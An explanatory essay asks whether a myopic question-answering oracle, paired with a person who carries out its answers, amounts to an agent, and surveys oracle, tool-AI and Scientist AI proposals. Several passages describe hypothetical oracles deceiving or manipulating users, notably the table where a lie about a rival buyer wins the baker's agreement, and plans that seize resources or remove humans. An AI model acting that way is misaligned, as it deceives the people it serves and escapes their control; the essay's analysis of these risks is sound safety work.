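# Does a myopic oracle plus a human who carries out its answers amount to an agent?

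## What a myopic oracle, a human executor and an agent are

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or operate machinery. A myopic oracle is one whose training scores each answer by itself, with no reward for anything that happens afterwards. Part of the appeal is safety, because an answer that nobody acts on changes very little.

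But people do act on answers. Suppose a woman wants to own a chain of bakeries in ten years. Each morning she describes her situation to an oracle and asks what to do next. She does it and reports the result the next morning. One answer is to call three landlords, and another, eight months later, is to hire an accountant. No answer is longer than a few lines, and nothing in the oracle's training depended on how anyone's business turned out. If she owns forty bakeries after ten years, something steered events towards that result the whole time. The main question is whether this repeated cycle, the loop, can steer the world over long periods as powerfully as an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out its own successive actions with no person between the steps. A second question is where in the loop the planning happens. Planning here means choosing a present action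 by comparing what different actions would lead to later.

### One turn of the loop

Write $s_t$ for the situation on morning $t$, $q_t$ for the question, $a_t$ for the answer and $u_t$ for what the person then does. One turn of the loop is

$$s_t \to q_t \to a_t \to u_t \to s_{t+1}$$

The person writes a question based on her situation, so the oracle's only information is what she reports and what it learned in training. The oracle answers, and the person acts on the answer. Her action, together with outside factors such as landlords, customers and the price of flour, produces a new situation. An autonomous agent acts without the question and answer steps, so its chain is $s_t \to u_t \to s_{t+1}$.

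The person therefore controls both what is asked and what is done, and she can use a lot of judgment or very little. A directing human holds the long-range aim, chooses the subgoals and decides which answers to use. Her questions may be narrow (which of these ovens burns least gas?) and her action may differ from the advice. A passive executor asks "what next?" every morning and does exactly what the oracle answers, so $u_t = a_t$ on every turn. These are two ends of a range, and a real person could move from near one end to near the other within a week, for example as she gets tired.

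Seen from outside, the oracle and the human together take in situations and produce actions, just as an autonomous agent does. The dispute arises from this similarity, but the similarity can't settle it, because a thermostat does the same.

### Where the idea came from

In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list post from December 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a goal of answering questions under simple constraints seems easier to specify than a goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish (Bostrom 2005). His example was a goal of finding the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and printing it on ten pages. He added that he had no settled opinion on the matter. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who thought oracles were easier to build than the alternatives but warned that asking one for any plan of action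 lets it optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by "using you as intermediary".

Seven years later, the academic paper *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It examined various methods of controlling such an AI and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

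In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI. He did so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a charity working on the risks of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well.

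Karnofsky took care to distinguish his tool from the oracles he had read about. He thought those were either hostile AIs shut in a box or AIs carefully engineered to want to be helpful, whereas a tool wants nothing and so has no reason to trick anyone. The distinction matters a good deal for whether to trust the answers. It matters less for the loop, because in both cases the system returns an answer and a person does the rest, so a tool of Karnofsky's kind is one sort of oracle. In his account, the system first searches for the best action, and this step is the same whether a person or a machine will then carry the action out.

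A similar loop, with a program in place of the person, appears in an earlier exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn argued that a safe oracle would be unstable because anybody could connect a trivial "master" program to it, such as one that repeatedly queries the oracle for the best packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The bakery example is the same loop with a person in place of the master program. Tallinn asked whether adding such a program would turn the system into what Bostrom called a genie (an AI that fulfils wishes) or a sovereign (an AI with an open-ended mandate to operate in the world). Karnofsky replied that it probably would, but not definitely, since a program that only sends packets might not accomplish as much as a well-funded,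 able-bodied human. His judgement about the software of 2011 is now dated, but it is still a reminder that the human executor is not obviously the weak part of the loop.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

"Myopic" can describe how a system is scored in training, what it remembers, or how far into the future its answers reach. Writers switch between these meanings, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

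A system scored only on the present episode can still forecast what happens in later ones. An episode is the stretch over which training adds up reward, which for a myopic oracle is one question and its answer. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger use a toy world with one button. Pressing it gains 1 point in the present episode and loses 10 points in the next. A system that maximises its score for the present episode presses the button even if it predicts the later loss perfectly, because that loss doesn't count towards the present episode's score.

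Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, insist on this kind of scoring for one of their designs, an oracle that must choose its answer from a short list. The oracle should optimize only for the reward from its next output, not for the state of the world after many questions. Otherwise, they warn, it might give a series of outputs that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination. Their version is looser than the strict one, however. In their worked example, the oracle names the company whose stock will do best over the next week, people act on the answer, and the oracle receives its reward only after the week ends, according to where that stock finished in the ranking. The episode covers a single answer, but the reward depends on how that answer affected the market. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a published prediction that a stock will rise can make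 it rise. A strictly myopic oracle is scored on the answer alone, before anyone has acted on it, so training does not reward it for moving the market.

A myopic system can have memory. Under the heading *IID vs Myopia*, the researcher Abram Demski distinguishes not remembering the past from not looking ahead to the future. His example is sequential prediction, where a system predicts each next item in a series. The predictor is myopic because it aims to get each item right in turn rather than to maximize overall accuracy, but it can still use every item it has seen so far. A system with no memory could also aim at the future, though Demski finds this more exotic.

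The oracle's lack of memory may matter little when a human keeps acting on its answers and returning with new questions. The baker can paste last month's notes into this morning's question. Even if she doesn't, the lease she signed in March still binds her in October, and the oracle's next answer starts from that situation.

A myopic oracle can still give answers that take the distant future into account. "Ring the landlord before noon" concerns the next few hours, while "Take the corner site, because the tram line reaches it in six years" depends on events years away. Both are short, and an oracle with no memory, scored on a single answer, could produce either. Suppose an experienced retailer scores each answer by how much good she expects it to do the business over ten years. This is non-myopic approval, a judgement of later usefulness given as reward before the outcome is known. She gives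 the score at once, for that answer alone, and the oracle's best way to score highly is to estimate the answer's effects over ten years.

So neither short-sighted scoring nor a blank memory implies short-sighted answers. Xu and Hubinger similarly distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, which is a property of how the trained system reasons. They write that the training might produce the cognition but is not sufficient for it, and they concede that no one has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. That is a reason to be wary of concluding from myopic training alone that a system doesn't think about the long term.

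### Who supplies the parts of an agent

There is no commonly accepted formal definition of an agent, but four components make up most of what a system must have, in some form, to act effectively. Goals are the things it tries to bring about. Implementation capacity is the ability to act in the world. Situational awareness is an understanding of the world relevant to its goals. Planning capacity is the ability to use that understanding to choose, from the available actions, those that further its goals.

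One person acting alone has all four, but they can also be split between different parties. A patient wants to get well, a doctor runs the tests and works out a treatment, and the patient takes the pills at home. A company is a legal entity with a purpose but no mind; its board understands the market and decides what the company will do. The loop also splits the four, and its two versions do so differently.

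| Component | Autonomous agent | Loop with a directing human | Loop with a passive executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The AI system, often from a user's instruction | The person | The person, who states the aim once |
| Implementation capacity | The AI system | The person | The person |
| Situational awareness | The AI system | Mostly the person, with general knowledge from the oracle | The person reports; the oracle interprets |
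| Planning capacity | The AI system | Shared: the person sets subgoals and chooses among answers, the oracle works out steps | The oracle |

The two kinds of loop look alike in the rows for goals and implementation but differ in those for awareness and planning. A directing human who loses the oracle is still a complete agent, though a less capable one. A passive executor who loses it still has a goal and the ability to act, but she has to start assessing her situation and planning for herself.

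The table also assumes that the oracle has no goals of its own, as its designers intend. But it may be hard to build strong, general planning capacity without accidentally introducing some goal-directed tendency, in which case the top row would need another entry.

### What "an agent in all but name" could mean

Someone who calls the loop effectively an agent may mean that it achieves as much as an autonomous agent, that it satisfies a definition of agency, or that it is dangerous in the same way. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

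The claim about achievement needs a measure, and optimisation power can provide one. It is how reliably a system brings about outcomes that rank high by some goal and would be unlikely without the system. This definition combines two ideas. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* describes producing good answers as hitting a narrow target in the space of possibilities, and a reader's comment on Karnofsky's proposal, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, defines intelligence as the ability to steer reality in specific directions with the resources available. For a fixed goal, starting position, set of resources and deadline, we can estimate optimisation power by dividing the probability of success with the system by the probability without it.

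Suppose one small bakery in a thousand grows to forty shops within ten years, and our baker would have a one in fifty chance of doing so on her own but would succeed nearly every time with the oracle. The loop then makes the outcome about a thousand times more likely than for a typical bakery. Her own efforts account for a factor of twenty, and the oracle contributes the remaining factor of fifty. So a loop can be very powerful even when the oracle adds rather little, if the person was already very capable. The deadline also matters, because a loop that takes thirty years to reach forty shops does not match an agent that takes ten.

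Whether the loop counts as an agent depends on the definition, and some definitions are easy to satisfy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, for instance, treats something as an agent if we can predict it more easily by supposing that it has beliefs and desires. A rival baker could predict the loop very well by supposing that it wants more shops. But she could have predicted the woman the same way before the oracle arrived, so we learn little from this test about what the oracle added. On Karnofsky's two-line account, the oracle alone is not an agent because it lacks the line that executes, but the oracle and the person together run both lines.

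Danger is the easiest of the three to separate from the other two. In 2011 Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that a powerful question-answering system would be enormously dangerous, "because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted". He worried that someone would use it to gain control of the world. Yudkowsky's worry does not depend on bad intentions. He imagines people using powers that no human could have invented to carry out merely human strategies, and asks whether the oracle would warn them if an answer put something they value at risk. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a case with neither superhuman powers nor bad intentions. It describes drivers who follow a navigation app as appendages of the tool. Because the app picks the best route for each driver separately, it can make the traffic worse for everybody. These dangers differ from the one people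 usually associate with an autonomous agent, which is that it pursues a goal its makers never intended and resists their attempts to stop it.

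## The view that the oracle and the person together form an agent

People who hold this view think that carrying out actions is the least important part of being an agent. They argue that if an oracle decides every step, the outcome is the same whether a person or a machine carries it out. The argument is strongest when the person is passive, so suppose that the baker follows the oracle's answer exactly each morning and owns forty shops after ten years.

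1. Write down how she behaved in those ten years: what she reported each morning, and every call, signature and payment she made on the oracle's advice.
2. Replace her with software that has a phone line, a bank account and the legal authority to sign, plus a robot for the physical jobs. The software reports to the oracle as she did and carries out each answer as she did.
3. The landlords and customers react to the calls, the money and the bread. If these are the same, the reactions are the same, and so is the situation the next morning.
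4. The oracle therefore gets the same report and returns the same answer, and this repeats every morning for ten years. The software also ends up with forty shops.
5. The oracle and the software choose and carry out their own successive actions with no person between the steps, so together they are an autonomous agent.
6. The loop therefore achieved as much as an autonomous agent, and its success never depended on the hands being human.

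We can put the same argument in symbols. Let $R$ be the rule by which the person turns a situation into a question, $O$ the oracle's rule for answering, $E$ the rule by which the person turns an answer into an action, and $W$ the way the world responds. The probability of a whole history is

$$P = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} R(q_t\mid s_t)\;O(a_t\mid q_t)\;E(u_t\mid a_t)\;W(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,u_t)$$

The person appears only in $R$ and $E$. If software with the same $R$ and $E$ replaced the person, every history would have the same probability, so the system would have the same optimisation power for any goal. The one extra assumption is that $W$ doesn't depend on who is acting. This fails if, for example, a landlord would rent to a local woman but hangs up on a machine, although in that case having a human carry out the answers is an advantage.

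I find the argument hard to fault, but it proves less than it seems to. The autonomous agent in step 5 is this same oracle with some software attached. The six steps don't rule out that another AI system, trained for years on the results of its own actions, might open forty shops in four years.

The argument also weakens if the baker is a directing human. Her actions then depend on her own aims and judgement as well as on the answer, so the software in step 2 would have to reproduce her aims and judgement too. The forty shops would still appear, but the software that replaced her might be doing much of the planning.

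### What the argument needs

The replacement applies to real people only if they carry out answers faithfully, and small lapses add up. Suppose the baker forgets or misunderstands an answer on one morning in a thousand. Over 3,650 mornings, the chance that she always follows the advice is $0.999^{3650}$, or about 2.6 per cent, so her history will almost certainly differ from that of the obedient software.

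A person who makes a mistake in carrying out the oracle's advice can still end up with the same result. If she reports the mistake the next day, the oracle advises her from her new situation, much as a navigation app finds a new route after a missed turn. Lasting damage comes from mistakes she doesn't report or can't undo, such as signing the wrong lease.

Her questions must also describe the relevant facts of her situation. If she writes the same question in two different situations, the oracle can't answer them differently. Suppose one site has a dry basement and another has a damp one, but she mentions neither. The oracle may recommend the damp site, while an agent with a moisture sensor would have avoided it. The software in step 2 does no better than she does, but only because we required it to send the same incomplete reports.

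The last requirement is time. The loop and its software copy both took ten years because we set them to the same pace, but software running on its own doesn't have to wait until morning for its next answer.

### An agent whose actions are text

One version of the view makes the oracle itself the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, describes an oracle interacting with a persistent world as an agent "whose action space is text-output". A world is persistent if the effects of one answer are still there when the next question arrives, as the baker's lease is. The report adds that such an agent has reduced controllability and action-bandwidth, meaning that it has less control over events than an agent with direct access to the world and can do less in a given time.

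Here the baker is part of the environment, along with the landlords, whereas in the substitution argument she is half of the agent. The oracle's text affects her first.

Genewein and colleagues then warn that even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the future easier to predict, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Such an oracle might steer the baker towards forty identical shops because it could forecast their sales more easily.

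That incentive depends on later answers counting towards the oracle's goal. A myopic oracle gains nothing from getting an easier question later, so the warning doesn't apply to it directly, even if the label "agent" does. The report accepts that myopic systems could, at least partly, avoid the drives to acquire resources and preserve themselves.

The broadest version of the view is that acting on an oracle's advice in any way makes the oracle an agent. That can't be right, because a woman who asks whether it will rain and then takes an umbrella hasn't turned the forecast into an agent. Critics add that nobody selected the oracle's answers for their effects. A more careful version is that the model alone is not an agent, but the model combined with a certain way of using it can be, even if we wouldn't call that way of using it an agent either. Habitually asking the model "what next?" and doing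 whatever it answers is a good candidate.

Stuart Armstrong gives a similar, older warning in *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky's proposal, but his depends on the machine having goals left over from its development. He suggests that it may be impossible to produce a superintelligent AI that never had goals while it was being developed. If its makers then fail to remove those goals completely, the tool will really be an agent that uses people to act for it. The substitution argument doesn't depend on such goals, because the aim of having forty shops is the baker's throughout.

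### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

Some writers think the danger lies in the plan itself. If so, it would not matter who carries the plan out. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as a computer program). He thinks pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

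He argues that plans for a goal that hard usually require knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Such plans are also more likely to succeed if they include steps to gather resources and remove threats, and humans are both a resource and a possible threat. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue on the same theme, adds that choosing actions by their consequences is a fairly simple procedure, while human values are highly complex, so most of the plans that work acquire resources in ways that conflict with those values.

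If this is right, an oracle that returns such a plan is dangerous even though it never acts. A person who passively carries out the plan in small steps over several thousand mornings is doing the same thing as pressing Bensinger's button.

The best-developed reply comes from Alex Turner, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on where such tendencies come from, grants that reality limits which plans can work. But he argues that which plan gets picked depends on how the system picks, and he calls this its psychology. A system that cares only about success chooses

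$$\arg\max_{p \in \text{Plans}} \text{SuccessProbability}(p)$$

while a system with a sound safety constraint chooses the likeliest success among the safe plans. The difference between the two success probabilities is what he calls the alignment tax. Suppose the baker's best honest plan works 90 per cent of the time, and a plan that includes bribing the planning officer works 97 per cent of the time. The tax is seven percentage points. Reality sets its size, but the system that chooses the plan determines whether to pay it.

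In a comment on Turner's post, a reader objected that a crude count of plans can still give very good predictions. For example, someone who closes an opening between two containers of gas will almost never trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. We can predict this without knowing anything about the person, even though a device that tracked every particle could in principle do better. Turner replied that he disagreed somewhat, and that in any case the danger would depend on how anyone draws from the space of programs, not just on the space itself. The reader left open whether AI resembles the gas, and I don't think the exchange settles it.

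Turner's point means that the person in the loop can help determine which plan gets picked. If she would refuse to pay a bribe, the loop ends up with a different plan from the one its software copy would carry out. Armstrong gives the example of a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start on it, but people would grow suspicious after the second murder and stop, so a tool that ranks plans by whether they will succeed when humans carry them out would not propose it.

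This exposes a gap in the substitution argument. Suitable software could do everything the baker did, but it might also have taken steps that she would not. The oracle and the person together match the agent only on plans that a person would carry out to the end.

To Armstrong, a tool seems slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". The plans that survive the filter are the ones people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late, and a search for such plans favours seductive ones. He also expects plans to score higher if they keep bringing people back to the tool for more advice. The baker can refuse the murders and the obvious bribe, but she has no reason to question a "consultancy fee".

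### Would the loop act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for telling an agent from a thermostat. Under this test, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) on learning that its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. It gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. If someone swaps the two cheese probabilities and the mouse learns of it, the mouse will start to head left, so it passes the test.

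By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat on its own is not an agent either, because it keeps its old rule when someone turns the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

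In the bakery example, suppose discounts used to bring customers in, but people have started to take them as a sign of stale bread. The passive executor reports that Tuesday's discount cut sales by a third, and the oracle stops recommending discounts, so the loop has adapted and passes the test. If she had asked "what next?" without reporting any results, the oracle would have kept recommending discounts and the loop would have failed.

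The daily report also separates the loop from a list of instructions. A recording of all ten years of answers would produce forty shops if nothing in the town changed, but it would go wrong as soon as one landlord refused.

Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it can't adapt when the effects of its actions change. An oracle that has finished training is also fixed in this way. But they count humans as agents partly because we can tell a human about such a change in plain language, and we can tell an oracle in the same way. If reading this description counts as learning that the world has changed, the oracle adapts. If the description is only another input to an unchanged rule, the oracle doesn't adapt, and adding a person who only carries out its answers doesn't produce an agent. I lean towards the first reading because the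 oracle's advice does change for the right reason, but their definition allows either.

In *Discovering Agents*, the closest match to the loop between the oracle and the person is a pair of programs called an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward from each available action, and its only objective is to make those predictions accurate. The actor's objective is to follow the critic, so it picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It responds to changes in the world only through the critic's predictions.

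The baker could be the actor. She asks the oracle what yearly profit to expect from each of three sites, is told £40,000, £55,000 and £20,000, and chooses the second. If the council moves the tram line, the oracle revises its figures and she chooses a different site. The oracle's objective is accuracy and she only picks the largest figure, yet together they reliably choose the most profitable site.

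Kenton and colleagues warn against a diagram that shows the critic as the only agent and omits the actor. They say an analyst who used it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as a single agent gives the right answer. I think this is the best formal support for the view, because it shows how a part that aims only at accuracy can belong to a whole that steers events. The match is imperfect because the critic's objective compares its estimates with the reward that follows, while a strictly myopic oracle is scored before anyone acts.

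### One agent or two

An agent can have other agents as parts. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit and would set them differently if its customers reacted differently to price. A firm consists of people, so having a person in the loop doesn't prevent the whole from being an agent too.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, extend this idea to groups that include machines. They build on the causal test and say that a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

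- It can generate actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- It can adapt its behaviour when that relation changes, so that it keeps up or improves its performance.

Functional agency comes in degrees and requires a system to find its own means but not its own ends. The loop fits this description because the baker supplies the aim. She and the oracle together meet all three conditions, whichever of them supplies the model of outcomes. Miehling and colleagues also argue that a system of humans, AI programs and their environment can have a collective agency that exceeds what its separate parts can do. In the systems they describe, however, the programs have tools for acting, and the human sets the task, clarifies it and gives approval. I am extending their account to a human who does the acting, which seems consistent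 with the three conditions.

We should be careful about what we conclude from a verdict of "one agent". When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a human and a robot that share a single goal, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. They call this result incorrect and hope that later work will distinguish the two. They also say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes, and that a coarser description may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. The same ten years at the bakery can be modelled with one variable for "what the bakery does", so that the loop looks like one agent, or with separate variables for the answer and the action, so that it may look like two.

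### A person with a map

The six steps seem to imply that a walker and a paper map together form an agent, since a robot that read the map and followed the same paths would reach the same village. Is this implication absurd enough to refute the argument?

I don't think the example of a walker following a map refutes the view that the oracle and the person together form an agent. The walker and the map together are an agent, but only because the walker already is one. When a bridge closes, the printed map still shows it, and the walker turns back. The example does count against the crudest version of the view, which implies that following a map in any way makes the map an agent.

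A navigation app with live traffic is a harder case. It changes the route when a road closes, and a driver who obeys every turn contributes very little to the choice of roads. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes Karnofsky as saying that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. Someone who holds the equivalence view can agree with him about the app and still say that the driver and the app together form an agent during the journey. But the app chooses only the roads to a destination the driver has picked. An oracle that answers "what next?" for a whole business decides about sites, staff, prices and debts, and the baker decides only what the business is for.

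We can see how much an adviser contributes by considering what would happen without it. The walker might arrive an hour late without the map, while the baker's chance of having forty shops, in the earlier example, falls from near certainty to one in fifty without the oracle. Defenders of equivalence can call both the walker with the map and the baker with the oracle agents, because their argument that the loop is powerful depends on how far the baker's chance falls.

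## The view that acting on an oracle's answers does not make the oracle an agent

People who hold this view think that whether the oracle is an agent depends on why it gave those answers rather than others. They can accept that the baker opened forty shops by following its answers, and that software in her place would have opened the same forty, without concluding that the oracle is an agent.

Much of the recent argument concerns Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offered it as an alternative to AI agents. In the comment thread on the proposal, one reader objected that acting on such a system's advice in any way makes it an agent. Another replied that this is clearly not true. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes,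 even if people try to prevent those outcomes. So an agent's outputs must change if people will respond differently. An oracle's answers follow a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people do with them.

### The contrary baker

Suppose the baker is choosing between a corner site that would earn £55,000 a year and a market site that would earn £40,000. She has fallen out with her adviser and now does the opposite of whatever it recommends. An agent trying to get her into the corner site would recommend the market site if it knew this. An oracle asked which site would earn more would still name the corner site, so she would choose the market site and earn less.

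Let $r(a)$ be what the person does on receiving answer $a$, let $U$ measure how good the result is, and let $T(a,q)$ measure how accurate $a$ is as an answer to question $q$. Then

$$a_{\text{agent}}=\arg\max_a U(r(a)), \qquad a_{\text{oracle}}=\arg\max_a T(a,q)$$

Her response $r$ appears only on the left. If she goes from obedient to contrary, the agent's answer flips and the oracle's stays put.

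This fits the test in *Discovering Agents*, which defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The oracle's action is its answer. The oracle would change its advice if it learned that discounts now drive customers away, because different advice would then be correct. But it would not change its advice if it learned that the baker now does the opposite of what it advises, because this changes the answer's effects without changing which answer is correct. The oracle alone therefore fails the test, even when the loop of oracle and baker passes it.

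The line is harder to draw in chess. A critic in the thread pointed out that anyone could train a system that only classifies chess moves by quality, and that calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" is enough to turn it into a player. A move is good because of what it leads to, so whether a classification is true depends on the move's effects.

But whether a move's rating is true depends only on the effects of playing the move, not on the effects of reading the rating. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins by force, but the person at the board always loses her nerve when told to give up her queen. The classifier still ranks the sacrifice first, whereas a program that picked its output to make her win would suggest a quieter move that she would actually play. Similarly, a true answer to "what next?" at the bakery depends on what the step would do for the business, not on how she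 will react to being told.

The defender of oracles in the thread conceded that people could get more agency out of an oracle by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop or by getting it to output plans. The defender found plans much less worrying, but thought that a feedback loop could in principle produce dangerous agency, just as long-horizon reinforcement learning can (training on rewards that depend on events far in the future). The bakery loop includes feedback and often plans too, so someone can hold this view without claiming that the loop is harmless.

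### Arbital's planning oracle

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, divides a standard agent's work into five steps:

1. It observes reality.
2. It uses the observations to build a model.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions or policies.
4. It chooses among them by how much it values the consequences.
5. It carries out the choice, then observes what happened and starts again.

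A powerful program might do some of these and not others, and Arbital calls such a program an advanced nonagent or pseudoagent. The obvious way to turn an agent into an oracle is to remove step 5 and let people do the carrying out. Arbital's main example changes step 4 instead. A planning oracle picks the plan that would turn out best if people followed it, without estimating whether they will. In symbols, it ranks each plan $\pi$ by

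$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \operatorname{do}(\pi),\ \text{HumansObeyPlan}]$$

where $\operatorname{do}(\pi)$ means that the oracle outputs $\pi$. An ordinary agent whose only action is to output text ranks it by $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \operatorname{do}(\pi)]$. If $p$ is the chance that people obey, this second quantity expands to

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \operatorname{do}(\pi), \text{obey}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \operatorname{do}(\pi), \text{refuse}]$$

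Anything that raises $p$ raises the agent's score, as long as obeying beats refusing. The planning oracle's score doesn't contain $p$ at all.

Suppose the baker would end up with five shops if she ignored the advice, and the system can print one of three answers.

| Answer | Shops if she obeys | Chance she obeys | Planning oracle's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the old dairy, with the debt explained honestly | 40 | 30% | 40 | 15.5 |
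| Buy the old dairy, with a false claim that a rival will buy it tomorrow | 39 | 95% | 39 | 37.3 |
| Lease a small kitchen | 25 | 80% | 25 | 21 |

The lie leads to one fewer shop, because she hurries and overpays. The agent still scores the lie much higher, at $0.95 \times 39 + 0.05 \times 5 = 37.3$, against 15.5 for the honest version. The planning oracle scores each answer as if she had already agreed, so the lie only loses a shop and the honest answer scores higher.

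The agent's way of scoring isn't always sinister. Human advisers often adjust their advice to what a person is likely to accept. Without the lie, the agent recommends the small kitchen, which she will probably accept, while the planning oracle still recommends a dairy that she will probably refuse.

The planning oracle's score doesn't reward winning the baker's agreement, but it doesn't penalise lying either. If the story about the rival made her work harder once she had agreed, and so led to 41 shops, the plan with the lie would score highest. The oracle also assumes obedience, so it could print Armstrong's plan of successive murders, which would otherwise score poorly because people would stop partway through. Printing such a plan may be the better way to fail, since the baker can read it and throw it away, which is harder with a plan designed to persuade her.

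There is also a technical problem, because the formula, read literally, treats her obedience as evidence about the world. If she would borrow £2 million only after inheriting a fortune, then assuming she obeys also means assuming she has inherited it, which makes a reckless loan look wise. The designer would have to specify that she obeys in the world as it is.

### An oracle that treats text as its means of acting

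A system that leaves out step 5 can still be an agent. Arbital describes someone who gives an AI only a text channel, treats its output as suggestions and calls the result an oracle. If nothing else about the AI has changed, it still outputs whatever text it predicts will lead to the best outcome, so it is an agent that acts through text, like the one Genewein and colleagues describe.

On this view, an oracle's safety has to come from how it selects its answers, not from the fact that it only answers questions. Myopic training doesn't guarantee the right kind of selection. The retailer who scores each answer by the good she expects from it is scoring myopically, but an answer that the baker will probably ignore does the business little good. If she scores carefully, she will therefore prefer persuasive answers, and training will select for persuasiveness as well as good sense. An oracle trained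 on her approval may be much closer to Arbital's text-only agent than to an oracle that selects answers only for their truth.

Arbital lists other ways such designs can go wrong. A system trained to imitate people may have to imitate their planning, which brings back the dangers of planning. A system that outputs only probabilities may be unable to choose what to think next, and so be "safe but useless, much like a rock".

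### How LawZero would build a predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit, is trying to build an oracle that meets this standard. Its researchers measure agency by affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

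The central component is a predictor. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, such as "this shop will make a profit next year", it returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Training pushes that number towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting from a broad prior and updating on a fixed set of data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such a predictor honest. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong because of bad data or too little computing power, but its answers never depend on how useful their effects would be.

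Two features of the training are supposed to produce this. One addresses Arbital's worry that a system that learns to continue people's text may also pick up the purposes they wrote it for. LawZero would therefore relabel the data to record statements as things people wrote. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true, and the predictor would have to work out whether he was right. Similarly, a landlord's email that calls a basement dry would be treated as evidence about landlords as well as basements.

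The other feature is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's deployed answers never influence which answers it learns to give. Bengio and colleagues require that no part of training reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying its answers. This rules out rewarding the predictor according to the baker's profits. It also rules out the subtler method of saving five versions of the predictor, trying each on real customers and keeping the one that did best. The retailer's approval is ruled out too, because she scores answers by their predicted consequences. Consequence-invariance is therefore stricter than the myopic scoring that defines a myopic oracle.

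The predictor may still learn about consequences. It can estimate what the corner site would earn, or what would happen if it published a gloomy forecast. Future training data can even include what later happened to the bakery, treated like any other record. Training on that record improves the predictor's forecasts about bakeries without rewarding it for having made this one grow.

Bengio and colleagues place agency outside the predictor, either in a scaffold (ordinary program code that calls the predictor by explicit, audited rules) or in "external human processes", which would include the baker. The scaffold also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The guardrail does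 deliberately select answers by their effects, but it does so in code that people can read.

Critics doubt that such a passive system could compete with one that runs experiments and seeks out information. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases and run code on the predictor's behalf. LawZero also adds a second component that chooses what to consider next, proposing hypotheses and lines of argument for the predictor to judge. In their design, any learned component that chooses which tool to call must be judged by whether it improves prediction. They concede that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. Their paper reports no experiments that would show how much ability the system loses under these restrictions.

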